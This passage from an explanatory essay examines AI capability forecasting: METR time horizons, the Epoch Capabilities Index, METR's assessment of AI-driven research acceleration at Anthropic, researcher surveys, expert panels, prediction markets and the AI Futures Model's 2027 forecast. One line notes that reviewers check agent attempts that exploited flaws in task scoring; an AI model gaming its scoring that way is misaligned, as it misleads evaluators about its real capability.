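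To make a forecast, the engineer only needs to know whether AI can do the work about as well as people, who also make mistakes. The engineer could reasonably conclude that AI is already close to matching people at calculation, yet have no idea when it will be able to inspect the wall.

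## Estimating how fast capability is changing

A demonstration shows what AI could do on one day. Judging when it will do more also requires estimating how fast it is improving, and people making unaided guesses tend to assume it improves by the same amount each year. Suppose AI could do half-hour tasks a year ago and can do one-hour tasks now. Someone who adds another half-hour each year will expect it to do 3.5-hour tasks in five years. If the length doubles every year instead, it will be able to do 32-hour tasks by then.

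Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a made-up pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. In these experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers. A warning worked better. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans in March 2020 pictured the spread of the coronavirus as a straight line, but that telling people to avoid this error raised their estimates.

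Neither study concerned AI, and a low forecast about AI can have causes other than exponential growth bias. The expert panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, barely above the 3.1 hours that METR published in May. Even with a doubling time of seven months, 3.1 hours in May would become about 6.7 by the end of December. Many panellists probably answered before METR's figure came out, so what looks like exponential growth bias may instead be a forecast of fast growth from an older, lower starting value.

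People who know about the bias can also make the opposite mistake and expect fast growth to continue indefinitely. An epidemic that doubles every three days slows down when it runs short of people to infect, and a trend in AI could slow down too.

### Why a small gain can matter

A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark may reflect almost as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A weak model's score on a hard benchmark stays near zero even as the model improves, because most of the tasks are still far too difficult for it. The score climbs quickly once the model is close to being able to do a typical task, then flattens when only the hardest tasks remain.

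Measuring progress in odds accounts for the way scores can rise slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in between. Going from 2% to 4% moves the odds of success from 1:49 to 1:24, multiplying them by 2.04. Going from 10% to 20% moves them from 1:9 to 1:4, multiplying them by 2.25. If each new version of a model multiplied the odds by 2.04, the scores would run 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75% and 86%. Someone who looked only at the second and seventh versions would see a leap from 4% to 60%, although the odds grew by the same factor with each version.

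Very low scores are also noisy. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, 2% and 4% differ by two successes, which could easily come from luck or from two faulty tasks that a model can pass by guessing. A doubling from a very low score is worth taking seriously if the benchmark is large or several benchmarks show similar gains.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress uses the length of tasks instead of a percentage score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

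1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
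3. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, it uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 to 20. One way to write it is

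p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length L, H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a made-up agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, so that its odds of success halve whenever the length doubles. It completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 99% horizon would be only about two and a half minutes.

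METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The lack of a 99% figure matters for any job in which one failure in five is too many.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons on an enlarged set of 228 tasks, including these:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
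| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals are widest for the strongest models because the set has few tasks long enough to challenge them. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added the Mythos preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is well below that limit, so it is a safer starting point for calculations than a 50% figure near the limit.

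A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon won't necessarily succeed half the time on any given two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

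The comparison is also with people who are new to the work. A programmer who has spent five years on a project may need 20 minutes for a repair that takes a newly hired contractor two hours. METR suggests thinking of its tasks as work for the contractor, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### How long a doubling takes

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the period measured. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's earlier task set, compared with 131 on the newer one.

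Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings is the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers. If it did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time too.

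If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. To find how long it takes to reach a given horizon, divide that horizon by H₀, take the logarithm to base 2 to get the number of doublings, and multiply by d.

A person works about 167 hours in a month. Going from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours to one of 167 hours is a 54-fold increase, or 5.75 doublings. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, 32 months if it doubles every 5.5 months, and 40 months if it doubles every 7 months. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach an 80% horizon of one working month in April 2028, around the end of 2028, or in September 2029, respectively.

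The choice of target affects the forecast date less than most people expect. Raising it from a horizon of one working month to two adds one doubling, which delays the date by only 4 to 7 months. Someone who thinks METR's tasks make AI's horizon look four times longer than it is would add two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, assuming the exaggeration stays at a factor of four.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

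Time horizons come mainly from one organisation's software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets a capability score C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, which says how sharply results on it respond to capability. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

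and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, this puts models and benchmarks on one scale even if no model has taken every test.

In a made-up example with two equally steep benchmarks, an old model scores 20% on benchmark A and a middle one scores 80%, so the middle model's odds of success are 16 times as high. On the harder benchmark B, the middle model scores 20% and a new one scores 50%, so the new model's odds are four times as high. The new model's odds should therefore be 64 times the old one's on either benchmark, even though the two were never tested on the same one. That means the new model should score about 94% on benchmark A.

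The index can keep measuring progress after older benchmarks become too easy, as long as someone adds harder ones. It also provides a second estimate of the rate of change. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI also found that growth in the top score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October.

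These two results are not fully independent, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and developers train models on such tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. The scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

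A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so some analysts convert scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a conversion that puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. A working month is 2.6 doublings longer, so the horizon would reach it between July 2027 and March 2028 at the same three doubling times.

That start value is questionable. Rising from 3.1 hours in May to 26.7 in September would take 3.1 doublings in under four months, or about one every five weeks. The fastest rate in METR's data is one every 89 days. Progress may have sped up that much, but a conversion that extends a curve beyond the measured range could also produce the same number.

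### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies use their newest models months before releasing them, so a change in the pace of progress may show up inside a company first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a change.

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

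The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds many internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could date unreleased models by when most employees got access to them.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
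| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The estimate's interval leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

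METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hasn't changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders can't test them.

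METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that figure is right, AI's help added about 0.7 to the earlier rate of 1, and everything else added about 0.2. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

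Readers can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers progress faster. METR disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions, and admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What the assessment implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

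Cotra assumes that AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for doubt about METR's figures, she uses a range of two to three.

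Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, researchers must do four times as much work to double progress on algorithms, and nine times as much to triple it. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more work. She arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten times, with every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

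Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls on the company's chat system. This agreement is weak support, since METR's trial of programmers found that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If progress were proportional to the cube root of researchers' work instead of the square root, tripling progress would take 27 times as much work. That is hard to believe, so the 1.9-fold estimate, or AI's share of it, would look too high.

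Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa found that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer for the same task.

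Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has probably passed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. The error bars are too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two.

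In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, because it is better at such work than he had realised and is improving faster. But his view of what would happen after that has changed only moderately. Researchers have sped up without running out of computing power for experiments, which counts against economists who expected that limit to slow research immediately. It could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may only work at larger scales than companies can yet afford.

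The strongest contrary evidence is internal data from other AI companies. Naam compares time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to AI. Going by his ratios, the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while horizons converted from the index for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This slower growth matters more for forecasts than the gap in horizon length.

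Part of the gap comes from the 80% threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so a 50% horizon would be far longer than 12 minutes. Critics of Naam also suggest that some of the tasks were impossible. If one in ten can't be done as written, a system must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in five can't, it must succeed on all the others. Anthropic might also be well ahead of both companies, but it hasn't published comparable data. None of these replies explains why OpenAI's figure grew so slowly.

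### Where extrapolation breaks

A measured trend can end because the test runs out of hard tasks. Even after METR doubled the number of long tasks, recent models could complete nearly all of them, and a system that passes every task could have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an updated measurement that includes far longer tasks. But timing several experts on a two-month job is slow and expensive, so the top of the scale will depend increasingly on estimates of how long people would take.

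Another weakness is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

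AI models are also improving at tasks that require judgement, such as designing tests. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while designs from models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two or three grades on such a scale aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on judgement, but there is no good measurement of how much slower it is.

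The trend also depends on inputs that can't keep growing at the present rate forever. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. That revenue pays for more computing power, and revenue growth had not begun to slow. But Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by a thousand.

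Suppose half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, and that growth halves. Overall progress then slows by a quarter, and the doubling time rises from four months to 5.3. Getting from 3.1 hours to a working month would take 31 months instead of 23.

Feedback from AI to AI research has the opposite effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same increase takes 18 months. Under such a trend, called superexponential, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. The trend would break before then, but perhaps not before AI had become far more capable than people.

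Past data can't easily separate these cases. For models up to March 2025, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a superexponential curve, but AI was contributing little to AI research then. According to Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and said it may be missing some.

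Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon wouldn't give a date for human-level AI, because there is no agreement on which horizon corresponds to human-level ability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 11 months if the horizon doubles every four to seven months.

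People fail at long tasks too, so an alternative is to compare AI with people's actual success rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. Some of this speed comes from the definition. The horizon is the task length at which the model's success-rate curve crosses the human one, and when the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement moves the crossing a long way. If the model's curve is higher at every task length, the curves never cross and the horizon has no limit.

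Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because they are less uncertain about the speed-up at which a company would no longer need programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how long the result takes to double. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, which is about 3.6 doublings. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always do so by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still right, but if they have become more prone to exaggerate as the models have become more impressive, the estimate is too short.

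## Reading the systematic forecasts

To get a date from a measured trend, forecasters must decide how much capability human-level AI requires and whether the trend will last. They do this in very different ways. AI Impacts asks thousands of researchers for quick estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel every month, the website Metaculus lets anyone take part, and the AI Futures Project builds simulations. Their central dates range from 2027 to 2116, though these are for different targets.

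### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2023 it invited everyone it could contact who had recently published in any of six conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong feelings about AI's dangers would have less effect on who replied. The survey took about a quarter of an hour, respondents were paid, and 15% of those invited took part.

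A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To check for this, AI Impacts looked up details of many non-respondents. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

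The wording of the questions had a much larger effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The first group's median for a 50% chance was 20 years. The second group's median chance was only 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the wording alone roughly doubled the forecast wait. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

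Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date even further, from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and don't know the cause. The order of the questions may contribute. Respondents to the occupations question had just named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a particular obstacle in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture an ordinary one. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but fear of disruption seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

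The survey also asked respondents, less directly, to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending those answers at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years, or 2042. That date is closer to the HLMI date than to the date for full automation, although it concerns single areas of AI rather than everything people do.

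### How thousands of guesses become one date

Grace and colleagues turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve showing the chance of HLMI by each year. They then average the curves, so the pooled chance of HLMI by 2040 is the mean of the individual chances. A minority who give high probabilities can pull this mean up. Among respondents who gave a probability for HLMI within 10 years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. For full automation within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median 10%.

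Averaging the years instead would be useless. A few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years.

Adamczewski pools the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median. The same survey then gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than 2047, although the survey responses are unchanged. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and pooling the two questions is also debatable because it hides the largest inconsistency in the data.

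Adamczewski's analysis is more useful for showing how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, so "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" describes their views poorly. He also found that the HLMI date received far more coverage than the date for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

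Between 2016 and 2022, the survey's date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it was 13 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and many researchers were probably reacting to the same products as everyone else. If so, the survey's shift isn't separate confirmation for someone who was impressed by ChatGPT in 2023.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, and its title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four to seven months, it grows between 8-fold and 38-fold in that time. So even the newest survey records what researchers thought before nearly all the systems described above existed.

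### A standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids much of this delay by surveying its members monthly and publishing sooner. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that members first estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does.

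| | Chance before 2100 | If it happens, 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Median superforecaster | 80% | | 2047 | |

Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These products are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, reporting that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 leaves out the condition and puts the date about seven years too early.

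A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 is also much higher than "experts say 2050" suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them. Many members would therefore not be very surprised if AGI arrived a decade or two earlier or later than they forecast.

A question about AI's impact by 2040 shows most clearly how the panel's views have moved. Members spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved,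 from 7.18 to 7.25.

On average, experts now give a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to agriculture's (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). This is well above their implied chance of AGI by then. Some of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, but some experts may think that AI can transform society without beating very good professionals in every office job.

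The panel may tend to err by expecting progress to slow down soon. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so even at a slow seven months per doubling, AI would get there in September 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power, but they may also have given a round number without doing this calculation. If they did the same with AGI, 2050 is also too late.

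### The dispute over "rapid progress"

Readers can easily misunderstand a panel's forecasts, as an earlier question shows. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. It reports a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between.

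A reader objected that the post had seriously misreported the answers. The question asked what share of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers were therefore expected shares of the panel, which can differ from the probabilities of the scenarios. For example, a member who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be generous and call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario despite giving it no chance. Another member who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to, would also answer 23%.

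The objection is logically sound, though it doesn't show that the experts' real probability was lower than 23%. The figure isn't safe to quote as a probability. The AGI question in the eighth wave is better in this respect because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree. The answers still depend on how strictly members expect the future panel to judge. A member who expects colleagues to keep finding faults with AI will give a later date than one who expects them to be easily satisfied, even if both predict the same technology.

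### Question platforms and markets

On Metaculus, anyone can give a probability or a date for a defined question and change it at any time. The site combines these answers into a community forecast, giving recent answers more weight. Unlike a survey, the forecast can change within hours of a new model's release, so a quoted Metaculus date means little without the day it appeared on the site.

The site has more than one question about general AI, and their conditions are unlike any of the five definitions described earlier. One question requires a single system to:

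- pass a two-hour imitation test against questioners who are trying to expose it,
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions,
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions,
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try.

Another question, about "weakly general" AI, has no robot task and includes an old video game. A system could meet the conditions of either question and still be unable to run a shop for a year, while a system that had automated most office work could fail the first because it lacked a good robot hand. These conditions let people settle the questions without arguing about intelligence, but the forecast date may follow progress on the hardest condition rather than on AI as a whole.

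In a prediction market, people risk money, or sometimes points, by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that these markets' central estimates for when AGI would arrive were in the 2030s, and that forecasts in general had moved there from mid-century over about five years.

Markets are less reliable for distant dates because traders could invest their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AGI exists, and a trader could otherwise earn 4% a year. In December 2026, a dollar due in 14 years is worth about 58 cents. Even a trader who is certain of AGI won't pay more than that, so the price isn't a direct measure of probability.

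Both kinds of site also attract people who already find AI interesting, because someone who expects AI to change little has less reason to spend time forecasting it. Nobody checks whether these forecasters represent anyone else. A panel chosen for its expertise has the same problem to a smaller degree.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

Some forecasters write down how they think AI progress works and calculate the consequences. Older models mostly projected the growth of computing power and investment. The AI Futures Model adds a loop in which AI helps improve AI. In its simulations, more computing power and better algorithms produce more capable systems. Those systems then lead to better algorithms by speeding up programming and, later, the choice of experiments.

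The inputs are uncertain, so each forecaster gives a range of values for each one. A computer picks a value from every range, simulates the years ahead and records when each milestone is reached. Repeating this many times gives a spread of dates, and the median is the main forecast. Two people who get different dates can easily find where they disagree by comparing their inputs.

The model's main early milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, they had moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which he attributed to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

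A simplified calculation shows how much that impression mattered. It starts from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and a constant doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.0 | October 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.0 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.4 | October 2029 |

About 18 of the 24 months come from the faster trend, which anyone can check against METR's data, and about 6 come from the lower requirement. The real forecasting model gives earlier dates than this simple calculation because AI's help makes later doublings quicker, but the split is probably similar. An impression of one AI model therefore influenced the April revision but didn't account for most of it.

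The group had also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Events had been unfolding roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a milestone that the scenario placed after 24 months would take about 37. That pace also put the Automated Coder in 2028.

### The forecast of a SAR in 2027

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues reported that they all now thought a SAR would likely arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's date for a SAR was now earlier than his April date for the Automated Coder, although a SAR is the harder milestone.

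The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This was much faster than their August model had predicted. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that acceleration by November. They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
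| AI Futures Model, using only runs with an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
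| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI can set off runaway progress by improving software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. It comes from discarding every model run that disagrees with a new measurement, which is reasonable if the measurement is accurate. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration at Anthropic were only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be an acceleration of 1.24, and most of the discarded runs might have been more accurate than the few that were kept. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the model's dates became later because the remaining runs were speeding up less sharply.

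The filtered model also assumes better AI judgement than the tests support. In its median case, AI already matched the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. AI models chose experiments at least that well in TasteVal, but they did barely better than guessing when picking the more promising of two safety projects.

The other methods don't assume a surprising jump, and most of them still give 2027. But they share much of their evidence. Anthropic's staff supplied the reported speed-ups, Anthropic published the automation levels, and METR studied Anthropic's models. If something about that company is misleading, such as a slow year before late 2025 or staff who overrate their tools, the error will affect several rows of the table. Agreement among these six methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate sets of data would be.

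Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their model could contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion. They also tried to work out why their August model had been wrong, but reached no firm answer. Until the reason is known, the corrected model could be wrong in the same way.

The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition matters because the same article calls for an industry-wide pause. Suppose a reader thinks that a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance. Their overall forecast is 47.5% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%), so they think a SAR probably won't arrive in 2027, even though they agree with the forecast as written. If governments or companies do slow development, the lack of a SAR at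 the end of 2027 won't show that Lifland and colleagues were wrong.

Their estimate of a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is less certain because it requires the SAR to arrive in 2027 and then improve AI so fast that AI can do nearly all remote work within months. A reader could accept the SAR date and still doubt that AI would improve that quickly afterward.

### Company leaders and staff

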